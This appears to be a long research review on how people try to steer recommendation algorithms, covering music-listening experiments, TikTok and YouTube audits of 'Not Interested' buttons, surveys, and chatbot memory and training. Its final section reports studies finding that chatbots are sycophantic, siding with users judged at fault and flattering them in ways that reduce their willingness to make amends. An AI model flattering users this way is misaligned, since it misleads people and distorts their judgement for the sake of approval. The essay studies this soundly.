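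Before the first session, the researchers told half the participants that they were testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn each person's tastes and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group received no such information. Combining the two stated purposes with the three information conditions produced six groups.

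None of these messages should affect a naive user's behaviour, but a strategic user should respond to both kinds. She has more reason to send signals if recommendations will follow, and she should choose the signals she thinks the algorithm uses. The table shows the average effects in the second session.

| What participants heard | Change in likes and dislikes | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more (compared with no information) | +2.9 | No significant change in quick skips or average listening time |
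| Listening time counts more (compared with no information) | −3.0 | No significant change in quick skips or average listening time |
| Personal recommendations will follow (compared with a study of general tastes) | +3.6 | 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other controls, shorter listening |

Changing a sentence or two in the instructions made a large difference to how people behaved. People who thought likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted. Those who expected recommendations listened to each song for roughly a fifth less time than those who didn't.

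Someone who wants to send signals through listening time should stay longer with songs she wants more of and leave the others sooner, so her listening times should become more spread out. The spread increased among people who were told that listening time counted and decreased among those who were told that likes counted, but neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The spread shrank significantly among people who expected recommendations, because they cut most songs short. The researchers suggest that people generally believe buttons influence recommendations more than listening time does.

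### Steering, or just helping out?

The information about likes and listening time had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. This counts against the idea that they were steering, because someone who won't receive recommendations gains nothing by adapting her signals to the algorithm. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may plan ahead out of habit, because they do so on real platforms. Participants may also have been helping the researchers' algorithm to learn.

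The researchers considered whether participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They argue against this partly because people who were told about listening time used fewer likes, although the message didn't mention likes. This argument is not strong, since telling people that an algorithm mainly uses listening time implies that likes matter less. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they would have had trouble guessing what the researchers were comparing. The promise also increased clicks on controls that none of the instructions mentioned.

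However, people who skip faster hear more songs in five minutes and so have more songs to rate. According to the paper's appendix, the promise of recommendations did not significantly increase the number of ratings per song heard, while the information about likes and listening time still had clear effects on this measure. So the promise mainly made people go through songs faster. The researchers interpret this as people sacrificing some enjoyment of the music to give the algorithm more to learn from. Alternatively, a study about discovering music may have put people in the mood to hear more of it.

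The promise of recommendations seems to have worked mostly on people who were already active. The share of participants who gave more than 20 ratings rose from 6% to 17% when they expected recommendations, but about 15% gave at most one rating either way. Telling people that likes counted got some to use the buttons who otherwise wouldn't have. The share who gave at most one rating was 4% in that group, compared with 15% among people given no information and 23% among those told that listening time counted.

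Frequent users of music services also responded more to the promise. They gave 4.7 more ratings when they expected recommendations, while infrequent users gave only 1.5 more, as expected if people steer more when they have more to gain. Age made less difference than the researchers predicted. When promised recommendations, people under 35 made 5.6 more quick skips and older people made only 1.3 more, but older people increased their ratings at least as much. Only the difference in skips was statistically significant.

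The experiment can't show whether steering works, because the player ignored everything participants did. It also didn't measure how much they enjoyed the songs, so we can't tell whether a participant who quickly skipped a song was giving up a guilty pleasure or just avoiding a bad song. Cen and colleagues were studying how people communicate with an algorithm, and they set inconsistent preferences aside. Five minutes of randomly selected pop songs is also unlikely to tempt many people to stay longer than they meant to.

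Their results do support the concern that a platform can misread its own data. If likes go up after a platform changes its algorithm, its staff may conclude that people prefer the new recommendations. But people may enjoy them less and be pressing "like" more often to get something else.

### Giving up money to train an AI

Pressing a like button takes almost no effort, but *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied a case where people had to give up money to influence an algorithm. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The proposals came from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI how to play.

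The research, done at Washington University in St. Louis, consisted of five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to the university. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even though this could cost them a few dollars. Payouts ranged from $1 to $6.

Rejecting a low offer resembles refusing the singer, since in both cases a person gives up something to teach an algorithm what she will accept. It is a better test of willingness to pay than the music player. But it isn't clear that the participants saw their rejections as an investment, because they kept behaving the same way after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

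In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers didn't ask about motives, and he thinks the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, the training task encouraged an impulse people already had. The listener's task is harder because she has to resist her impulse to accept the singer.

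Still, people who keep rejecting low offers after the reason has gone are behaving somewhat like the users Shirali assumes, who stick to their habits. But a habit can outlast its usefulness. A listener who had trained herself to refuse the singer at work might also do so in the evening, when she wants to hear the singer.

### What people know about the algorithm

A user who wants to steer also needs some idea of how the algorithm will respond. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* tests how well people work out what an algorithm does by watching it. Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that one of 25 algorithms had ranked. They then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They learned whether each answer was right during a practice round, then took a test without feedback.

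The researchers expected people to predict well only if an algorithm met three conditions. The concept behind the ranking had to come readily to mind, it had to be a single idea, and people had to apply it in much the same way as the algorithm did. When an algorithm met all three, participants got 85% of their predictions right on average. Otherwise they got 54% right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

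Technical simplicity mattered much less. People predicted one algorithm well even though it used a neural network to find extremely toxic posts, because they can recognize toxicity. They did badly with an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns, because they rarely thought of that rule, and with formulas that combined likes, reposts and views in unfamiliar ways. The ranking formulas of real feeds mix many signals, so the same theory implies that many of them will be hard to predict.

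When people didn't know what an algorithm was doing, they usually fell back on familiar explanations. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought that likes, reposts or similar figures played a role. Some participants added another factor each time a prediction failed, and ended up with a list of factors but no idea how they fitted together. A theory like that is almost impossible to disprove, so someone on a real platform could act on it for months without finding out that it was wrong.

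Some people predicted well with the wrong theory. In the feed ranked by likes, for example, posts with more likes also had more reposts, so people who thought reposts counted still got the right answers. Being right by luck doesn't help with steering. Suppose a music player recommends songs similar to those a user plays to the end, and she usually presses "like" on the same songs. If she believes likes determine her recommendations, she will predict them quite well. But if she wants fewer songs by a certain singer and stops liking them, while still playing them to the end, her recommendations won't change.

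The experiment also used fixed rankings that were the same for everyone in a group, so participants couldn't influence them. The paper leaves to future research whether people can predict how an algorithm will react to their own behaviour. The listener may need only a simple, familiar idea, such as "If I skip this singer, I'll get less of this singer", but it's still an open question whether the player works that way.

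Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users which video they would engage with if they wanted to see more sport, offering a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performed in a historic venue and a make-up tutorial. Most chose the beard-cutting tutorial. To see less make-up content, most chose American football in one question and weightlifting in another. More than half explained their choices by associating the videos with men or women.

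These answers suggest that people expect TikTok to sort them into groups and recommend what others in their group watch. Collaborative filtering can work roughly like that, and the game in which hiking fans avoid comedy depends on a similar inference. But the survey didn't test whether TikTok would respond as people expected. Someone who watches a beard-cutting tutorial to get more sport may only get more videos about beards.

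### How many people say they steer?

The questions about beards and make-up came from a survey that Haupt and colleagues ran in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited TikTok users in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed 100 complete responses. Most respondents were between 30 and 59, older than the typical TikTok user. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. In answers the researchers sorted by hand, 21% said they made sure to watch the kinds of content they wanted more of, and 17% mentioned explicit signals such as likes and follows.

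The wording probably helped produce this result. The researchers tried to avoid leading questions and never used the word "strategize", but they asked "Which actions do you take to curate the content", which presumes that people take some. They had also just asked participants to explain why TikTok showed them certain kinds of videos, so participants were already thinking about the algorithm.

A less suggestive question in the same survey asked what people would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. Of the 100 respondents, 59 would change nothing, including 14 who wanted to keep their recommendations personal. Nine would watch videos they now avoid for fear of clogging their feed, and another nine would explore more new topics. So about 18% seem to hold back because of what the algorithm might learn. Ten others would watch things they didn't want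 to be associated with, which has more to do with privacy. The 18% leaves out people who steer by liking or watching more, so it probably understates how many people steer.

Cen and colleagues also surveyed the participants in their music experiment. They asked, "Do you ever try to 'talk' to your algorithm or 'hide' things from it?" One of their two examples was giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar songs. They counted an answer as strategic only if the person expected an action to affect later recommendations and changed her behaviour because of it. By this standard, 47% behaved strategically, 28% didn't, and 25% gave unclear answers.

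The 47% figure is imprecise. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the standard deviation between sessions was 19 percentage points, so a single session could easily have put the figure below 30% or above 65%. The participants had also just spent two sessions using a player whose instructions drew attention to what the algorithm learned from them.

A more recent survey, about recommendation systems, gave people lists of answers to choose from. It was one of 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studied whether language models can stand in for individual survey respondents. The survey included answers from 591 real people. Of those who answered questions about TikTok, 53% said they used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or fewer similar videos. The figure for Netflix was 54%.

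They also asked how people react to content or advertisements they don't want to see again. For TikTok, 51% said they scrolled past faster than they otherwise would or changed how they interacted with other content. For Netflix, only 31% said so, perhaps because users mostly choose from a menu and have less to scroll past.

| Survey | People who answered | What the question asked | Share who steer by this measure |
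|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 TikTok users | What they do to curate their feed | About 60% |
| Haupt and colleagues | The same 100 | What they would do differently in a private mode | About 18% |
| Cen and colleagues | About 650 people in the music experiment | Whether they ever "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it | About 47% |
| Peng and colleagues | 234 people about TikTok, 392 about Netflix | Why they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 53% and 54% |
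| Peng and colleagues | The same people | How they react to unwanted content | 51% and 31% |

Most of these figures are close to half, but they don't measure the same thing. The first and third come from questions about anything of the kind people have ever done, so someone who once disliked a song to get rid of a genre counts as much as someone who manages her feed every day. A list of possible answers can also suggest the idea of steering to respondents. All the respondents came from websites where people take part in research or do small tasks for money, and they may think more than most people about what a website learns from their clicks.

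Even if half of all users steer, they may do so rarely. The tiny share of explicit signals that Chen and colleagues reported is compatible with the surveys if many people press a button occasionally and hardly anyone does so regularly.

People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. In the music experiment, participants who said they hadn't changed how they interacted with songs still responded to the information about likes and listening time. Their responses did not differ significantly from those of participants who said they had changed. Surveys may therefore miss some steering that people do without noticing.

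Language models can't replace people in these surveys. Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and had it respond as that person's "digital twin". The twins greatly overstated how much people steer. On Netflix, 99.5% of them reported using the thumbs buttons strategically, compared with 54% of the people they imitated. The twins' answers also called for about five kinds of control over recommendations, while real people wanted about two. In the researchers' other studies, the twins also responded more rationally than people did.

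### Methods, from skipping to second accounts

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu, a Chinese site for sharing posts and videos, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that people often skip a post quickly or click on one because they expect the algorithm to notice. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback". It falls outside engineers' usual division between explicit signals, which people give on purpose, and implicit ones, which the system reads from ordinary behaviour.

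Interviewees used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to get rid of inappropriate content and to make recommendations more relevant. They also skipped and clicked deliberately, both to make recommendations more relevant and to get more variety. When they were just watching or reading, they mostly gave signals without meaning to. If a platform records only the skip, there is no way to tell whether the person intended it as feedback.

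The paper opens with the example of Ariela, a design student whose feeds have become repetitive. On Douyin, she quickly skips videos of a kind she usually enjoys, hoping to get something different. This is close to refusing the singer, although her problem is boredom and she seems to have no trouble skipping the videos.

The free-text answers that Cen and colleagues collected include several other methods. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another sometimes left a playlist running for a day or two to get recommendations in its genre, and a third left the room while a video played so that YouTube wouldn't pigeonhole them. Leaving content playing unattended avoids the trade-off in Shirali's model, because the user sends the algorithm a signal about a kind of content without having to sit through it. She gives up nothing if she wasn't going to use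 the platform then anyway.

Others used a private browsing window to keep a passing interest out of their recommendations, or had separate accounts for different moods. Cen and colleagues suggest that inconsistent preferences may be one reason people have several accounts. A work account would signal at the start of each session that the listener is at her desk, so the player wouldn't have to infer this from her refusals. She would still need the habit of turning the singer down.

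People also watch and like things for reasons unrelated to their own recommendations. In the survey by Peng and colleagues, 11% of people on TikTok and 7% on Netflix said they sometimes watched, listened to or liked things they didn't particularly enjoy, to be polite or to support the creator. About 4% on each platform said they had liked something because of social pressure. These shares are small, but they mean that even deliberate signals don't always reflect what people want.

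One TikTok user in the survey by Haupt and colleagues was in a situation closer to the listener's. This person thought certain videos kept appearing because "I almost always get sucked into watching them", which the algorithm treated as a sign of liking them, though they were mostly background noise. The respondent didn't mention doing anything about it. Another respondent made sure to finish videos in the "correct" category, even dull ones, and to skip videos in the "wrong" ones. Both had a theory of how the algorithm learned, so knowledge alone doesn't explain why only one of them described acting on it.

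### Nobody has measured how far ahead people look

None of these studies measured how much time people spend on steering, how hard they find it or how many interactions ahead they plan. The music experiment comes closest to measuring planning, because it compared people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. But the recommendations were due at the end of the same study, so it shows at most that people will plan a few minutes ahead. The surveys asked whether and how people steer, but not how long they keep it up. The playlist that ran for a day or two is one of the few hints about duration.

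The ultimatum game could measure how far ahead people look. Suppose an AI keeps making the same low offer until a participant rejects it once, then offers $4 in every later round. Rejecting an offer of $2 gives up $2 now and gains $2 in each later round. By Shirali's formula, rejecting is worthwhile for someone who looks more than two rounds ahead.

| First offer | Later offers after one rejection | Critical horizon (rounds) |
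|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $4 | 2 |
| $3.00 | $4 | 4 |
| $3.50 | $4 | 8 |

In a game with many rounds, a participant with an effective horizon of five would reject $3 but accept $3.50. The highest offer a participant rejected would therefore indicate how far ahead they looked. Since people also reject offers they find insulting, the researchers would need a comparison group whose rejections had no effect on the AI. They would also have to tell participants how the AI responds, or they couldn't distinguish short-sightedness from doubts about whether rejecting an offer would work.

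A music experiment could vary the delay instead. Some participants would expect recommendations right away and others a week or a month later, and any difference in how much they skipped and rated songs would show how quickly the motive to steer fades as the delay grows. To study people in the listener's position, the researchers would also have to ask participants beforehand which music they wanted while working and which songs they found hard to turn off. The player would then have to offer the songs they found hard to turn off, and adapt when they refused them.

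## Audits: what happens when an account tells TikTok to stop

The music experiment used real people and a player that did not respond to them. In an audit, researchers script what automated accounts watch and press on a real platform, then record how its recommendations change. These accounts have no impulses to resist, so audits can't show how hard steering is for a person, but they do show how a platform responds to known signals.

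In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, researchers at Northeastern University tested whether a TikTok account that has been watching a topic can get that topic out of its For You feed. The feed shows one video at a time and adapts to what the user watches and skips.

### Accounts with copied histories

The researchers chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics and ran the experiment five times for each. In each run, an account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping all others within two seconds. Another account skipped everything, to show how common the topic was without any training.

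| Topic | Share of feed after training | Share without training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

ChatGPT labeled videos as on or off topic, and its labels matched human raters' about 95% of the time. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true cooking shares are probably somewhat higher.

The researchers then copied the trained account's For You history into several new accounts, so that the accounts differed only in what they did next. Ordinary users can't make this comparison, because a user who presses a button can't see what her feed would have looked like if she had skipped the video instead. In a check of the method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

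### Watching a video, then refusing more

In a preliminary test with cooking videos, two copies of an account kept watching them, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". Each copy saw 200 videos.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

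The last share was not significantly different from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. (Even the accounts that kept watching got fewer cooking videos than the 44.5% above, possibly because the researchers didn't copy the 25 videos from the search.)

The accounts that pressed the button sent TikTok conflicting signals by watching each cooking video and then rejecting it, as the listener would if she heard the singer out and then asked for less of the singer. TikTok gave more weight to the rejection. Because these accounts skipped all other videos, an algorithm designed only to maximize how long they watched the next video would have kept showing them cooking.

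In the main experiment, both skipping videos and pressing the button led TikTok to show less of the topic over time. The button worked significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting). In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

### When the account starts watching again

For another 200 videos, one account for each method kept refusing the topic while its twin went back to watching every video on it. The researchers called it a relapse if the twin received significantly more videos on the topic than the account that kept refusing.

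| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A user who has skipped a topic for 200 videos and then gives in can expect it to come back. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs with skipping and 5 of 15 with the button, so pressing the button seems to work better. But if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the differences between topics are based on very few runs.

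A relapse in this sense doesn't have to return the feed to its earlier state, although the paper reports that the topic came to dominate many feeds again. The accounts watched every video on the topic that came up, so the results don't show how many a user could watch without bringing the topic back.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 real TikTok users in the United States, which gives a rough idea of how well skipping works. The Post counted the videos on a topic among the 50 a user saw before a given video and the 50 she saw after it, then compared the change when she watched that video with the change when she skipped it. On average, undoing the effect of watching one full video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

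If these effects simply add up, skipping reduces cat videos only for a user who watches fewer than about 43% of those she sees. For mental health videos, the limit is about 31%, so someone who skips two out of every three would still not see fewer of them. Shirali's model has a similar limit, where the listener must accept the singer less than half the time before the platform does better by offering calm music.

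The Post's figures are observational, and people who finish a video may also like it or search for more. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete. The analysis also couldn't test the "Not Interested" button, because the data TikTok gives users about their own accounts don't include presses of it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

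### How TikTok differs from the model

The cooking result agrees in direction with Shirali's Theorem 6.2, in which a user can reveal her type by pressing a button while still accepting some of what tempts her. TikTok required less of users than the model's algorithm, which requires the listener to reject the singer about half the time as well as press the button. The automated accounts rejected nothing and still got less cooking.

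One possible reason is that people who reject videos are more likely to leave the app, so even a platform interested only in viewing time would have reason to respond. The audit can't show whether TikTok responds for this reason or because its policy is to respect users' requests.

TikTok also responded more slowly than the model assumes. One press is enough in the model, but the two accounts in the cooking test each had to press about ten times. The leniency makes up for much of the delay. Suppose the listener has to press ten times but can hear the singer in full each time. With the earlier numbers, she gets 0.7 from each of those ten interactions and 1 from each later one, instead of 0.8 throughout. Steering is then worthwhile if γ^10 > 1/3, which requires a horizon of about 10 interactions, compared with about 30 when she also had to turn the singer down half the time.

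The model has no counterpart to relapse, because nothing the listener does after a refusal can undo it. A real platform has good reason to keep updating. Someone who tires of cooking videos in January may take up cooking in March, and a feed that ignored the renewed viewing would serve that person badly. But the renewed viewing may also be a lapse rather than a new interest.

A user who wants to keep a topic away therefore has to keep refusing it. The loss from doing so can be small. If the singer came up in one interaction out of ten and the listener pressed the button each time, the listener would still average 0.97 per interaction, compared with 0.8 if she never steered. But she has to press it reliably, and the critical horizon doesn't measure reliability.

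### Other topics, other years

The Northeastern researchers don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Their accounts were new, had one interest each, and never liked, shared or commented on anything. The accounts also had only a few hundred videos of history, and they rejected the topic every time it appeared, which few people would manage. All this probably makes steering look easier than it is. But the accounts never showed an interest in anything else, whereas a person who rejects cooking videos and watches gardening videos also gives the algorithm something to show in their place.

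Other audits suggest that the response depends on the topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 automated accounts that watched, liked and bookmarked videos matching their assigned interests. Feeds adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to polarising topics such as vaccination and climate change, with the exception of US politics. In a pilot test for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not end up with clearly partisan feeds, so the researchers had to make them search for partisan channels as well.

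The algorithm may also change. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) found that following a creator influenced the feed most, ahead of watching and liking. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated such tests more than three years later and found that watching had the strongest effect.

Part of that difference may come from the method. Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts through TikTok's website, and when they later requested the accounts' data, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. Researchers who audit TikTok through the website could therefore conclude that explicit signals are weak when TikTok has failed to record them. The Northeastern researchers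 avoided this problem by using the phone app, but their results describe the algorithm at one point in time, and TikTok could change the button's weight later.

### The same YouTube button, at 11% and 88%

Two studies from 2022 came to very different conclusions about YouTube's controls. In one, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) ran an experiment with 22,722 real users who volunteered. They compared each control with a dummy button that sent no feedback, and counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected.

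In the other study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had 139 automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. Depending on the topic, it then made up between 20% and 37% of the homepage recommendations. Each account then tried one method of getting rid of it, repeating that method 40 times.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla's *Does this button work?*) | Reduction of the topic on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
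|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removing videos from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |

Persistence probably explains much of the gap. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 participants rejected 30,314 videos over nearly seven months, or about five each, possibly on five different subjects. The automated accounts rejected one subject whenever it appeared on the homepage, in up to 40 rounds within a few hours, and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's participants kept using YouTube as usual, and the study acknowledges that what they watched later may have justified some of the recommendations it counted as bad.

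YouTube objected to the Mozilla study too, saying the study "doesn’t take into account how our systems actually work", as infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) reports.

The studies also measured different parts of the site. Liu and colleagues found that no control had a significant effect on the recommendations next to a playing video, and Mozilla found weaker effects there than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on the video being played than on anything the user did before.

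This is bad news for YouTube users with inconsistent preferences. On the homepage, a user's system 2 has a chance to decide whether to start watching, and the button can help her avoid starting. Once she is watching a video of the kind she wanted to avoid, system 1 may well be in charge, and the button does little to help her stop, because the list beside the video will show more of the same however often she has pressed it.

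Watching something else works less well than rejecting content. Accounts that watched neutral news instead saw an average of 38% less of the topic on their homepages. Accounts that only refreshed the homepage saw somewhat more of the topic at the end than before.

Small differences in viewing time may matter on YouTube as well. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), an audit of its short-video feed, found that the algorithm treated differences of a few seconds as strong evidence of preference. A user who hesitates before skipping a video may therefore weaken the signal that she doesn't want it.

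### Finding the button

TikTok users can reach "Not Interested" by opening the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding the video. Neither is obvious to someone who wants to see less of something. YouTube puts its version in a three-dot menu.

Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of those who use YouTube didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Lack of awareness seems to be a bigger problem than lack of interest, since 83% of people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to remove them. They rated it 3.4 out of 5 for effectiveness. "Don't recommend channel" got 4.1, though it did worse in the audit. It is easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become less common.

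Other data suggest that many people use such buttons at least occasionally. Of the 34 users Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", and one said that you have to keep giving feedback before the feed "will gradually adjust". On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, about 29% of users in one dataset had given negative feedback on at least one video, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

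In Shirali's terms, a hidden button has a higher cost, c. If hunting through menus each time raised the cost from 0.1 to 0.3, the listener's critical horizon would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 interactions. If she didn't know about the button, the horizon would be 5, as in the game without one.

Controls for teenagers have similar problems. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Available but Not Usable*, asked 11 teenagers to complete tasks such as setting a time limit or making an account private on apps they already used. Most attempts took more effort than the direct route required. The tasks did not include using "Not Interested", but a teenager who struggles to find a time limit in the settings may not think to look for "Not Interested" under "Share".

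In 2025, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and researchers at two American universities tested 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers. The campaign group Fairplay (2025) reports that 64% were ineffective and 17% worked as Meta described. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* lists the "not interested" feature among those that didn't work effectively. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools. The testers rated each tool red, yellow or green, so the ratings don't show whether a button removes a tenth of the unwanted videos or half of them. The Social Science Research Council has published an account of a similar test on four platforms, in which 51 of 86 child safety features were broken, missing or too hard to find.

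### Why users still complain

Kailey Stephen-Lane, a TikTok user quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, had to stop using the app for a while because videos about obsessive compulsive disorder were making her symptoms worse. She said that clicking "not interested" "doesn't seem to work anymore". One of Mozilla's participants said that unwanted YouTube videos always come back eventually.

Such complaints are compatible with the audits, because the automated accounts reduced a topic by rejecting it consistently, while a person may reject some videos on it and watch others. Mental health videos also seem unusually hard to get rid of, based on the Post's data. Even watching videos about romantic relationships made users more likely to be shown mental health videos. Someone could therefore reject every video about her disorder and still unknowingly bring more into her feed by watching videos on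 other topics.

People may also want more than the button can give them. At best, the accounts in the cooking test went back to seeing what TikTok shows someone with no history, which included three sports betting videos in 200. A recovering gambler who watches 200 videos a day would still see three betting videos daily, and could reasonably say that the button doesn't work. The Northeastern researchers also say that a statistically significant change may still fall short of what users expect.

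Some users don't want a topic to disappear. Amy Russell, another of the users in the article, learned from TikTok that she might have ADHD, and her diagnosis and treatment changed her life for the better. Later the videos became stranger and less trustworthy, and scrolling past them didn't seem to help. The computer scientist Laura Edelson suggests that mental health videos may be hard to get rid of because people want them only sometimes. The listener likewise wants to hear the singer in the evening but not at work. Neither skipping nor pressing "Not Interested" lets a user say when she would like to see something again.

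## Chatbots: approval in the moment and interests judged later

Unlike a TikTok user, a chatbot user can write what she wants and when, with requests such as "keep it short" or "tell me when I'm wrong". But she also rates replies and decides whether to come back, and these signals may contradict her requests.

### Three ways a chatbot adapts

A chatbot adapts within a conversation because its model processes the earlier messages each time it replies. If the user asks for short answers, her request is part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply.

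From one conversation to the next, a chatbot relies on settings and stored notes. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says changes to these instructions take effect immediately, even in existing chats. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes ChatGPT's memory as a combination of saved details, which users can ask about or delete, and insights from past chats. OpenAI's help pages don't explain how the system selects those insights.

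Users seldom decide what goes into ChatGPT's memory, although OpenAI has told them "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that the system made all but 4.6% of them without a direct command from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT initiated 96% of memory entries. A chatbot's memory, like a feed, therefore relies mostly on implicit signals.

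The third way is training. Companies collect people's judgements of replies and train the model to produce replies that people would rate highly. Shirali notes that this often relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes users have consistent preferences. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second.

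Suppose a company collects a million comparisons between a flattering reply and a candid one, and 60% favour flattery. The flattering reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If one user changes 100 of her votes from flattery to candour, the gap shrinks to about 0.4050. Closing the gap would take 100,000 such changes. A single user therefore has almost no influence over the training that shapes the chatbot's default behaviour, though she can steer her own conversations, and her settings and memory if she attends to them.

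### The engineer and the therapy client

Shirali's engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations. The model fits the incentives here, but he can get what he wants without refusing anything. He can write "one line, please", and the next reply will probably be shorter. Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to him, a long one is worth 0.8, and the effort of writing the request takes away 0.1. Asking gives him 0.9 instead of 0.8, so he would do it even if he cared only about the next reply.

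His incentives may not even conflict with the company's. If it charges a flat monthly fee, longer answers cost more to generate but bring in no extra money.

The therapy client, whose chatbot keeps validating his feelings, fits the model less well. In the model, his system 2 only decides whether to start, but in a real conversation he makes many more decisions, such as whether to ask for a second opinion or question a comforting reply. The model also assumes he knows that a validating conversation is worth less to him than a more demanding one. If he thinks validation is good therapy, he has no reason to ask for anything else, even if he looks far ahead.

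Unlike Shirali's algorithm, the chatbot doesn't need to estimate the user's type before it starts validating him. It may agree with everyone because its training rewarded agreement.

### Flattering replies get better ratings

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that the poster was at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

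The researchers also ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got support with those who got criticism.

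| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the supportive chatbot again for similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

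A warm tone had no significant effect on how participants judged the conflict. Labelling a reply as coming from an AI made them trust it less, but supportive replies swayed them just as much. So neither a more neutral tone nor a warning label seems likely to protect users.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement, because readers had already found the poster to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

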